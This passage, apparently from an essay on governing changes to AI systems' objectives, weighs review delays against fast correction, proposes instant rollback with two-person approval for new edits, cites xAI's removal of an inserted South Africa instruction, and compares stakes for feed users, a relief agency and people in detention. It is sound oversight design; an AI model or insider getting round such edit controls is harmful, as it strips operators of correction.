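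Review also delays edits, and a month is a long time if an alert is harming patients. The proofs about incomplete objectives hold only if the operator can keep editing without hindrance. Restoring an earlier version is usually safer than introducing a new one, because people already know how the earlier version behaves. A company could therefore let one employee undo a recent edit immediately but require a second person's approval for anything new. In an emergency, it could allow a new edit that expires after a few days unless an independent reviewer approves it. The rule for undoing edits would have let xAI remove the instruction about South Africa at once. It would also let an insider undo a recent correction, so every reversal would still need a prompt review.

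How strict the limits should be depends on who has to live with the result. Someone who turns down politics in their own feed can turn it up again, and needs protection mainly from people who change the setting without permission. The relief agency's members share the result, so they need to see one another's weights and reasons. A person in detention cannot edit the criteria, may not know what they are, and could wait weeks for a judge to review the decision. In detention decisions, it is easier to justify delaying a change that tightens the criteria than delaying the correction of an error that keeps people locked up.
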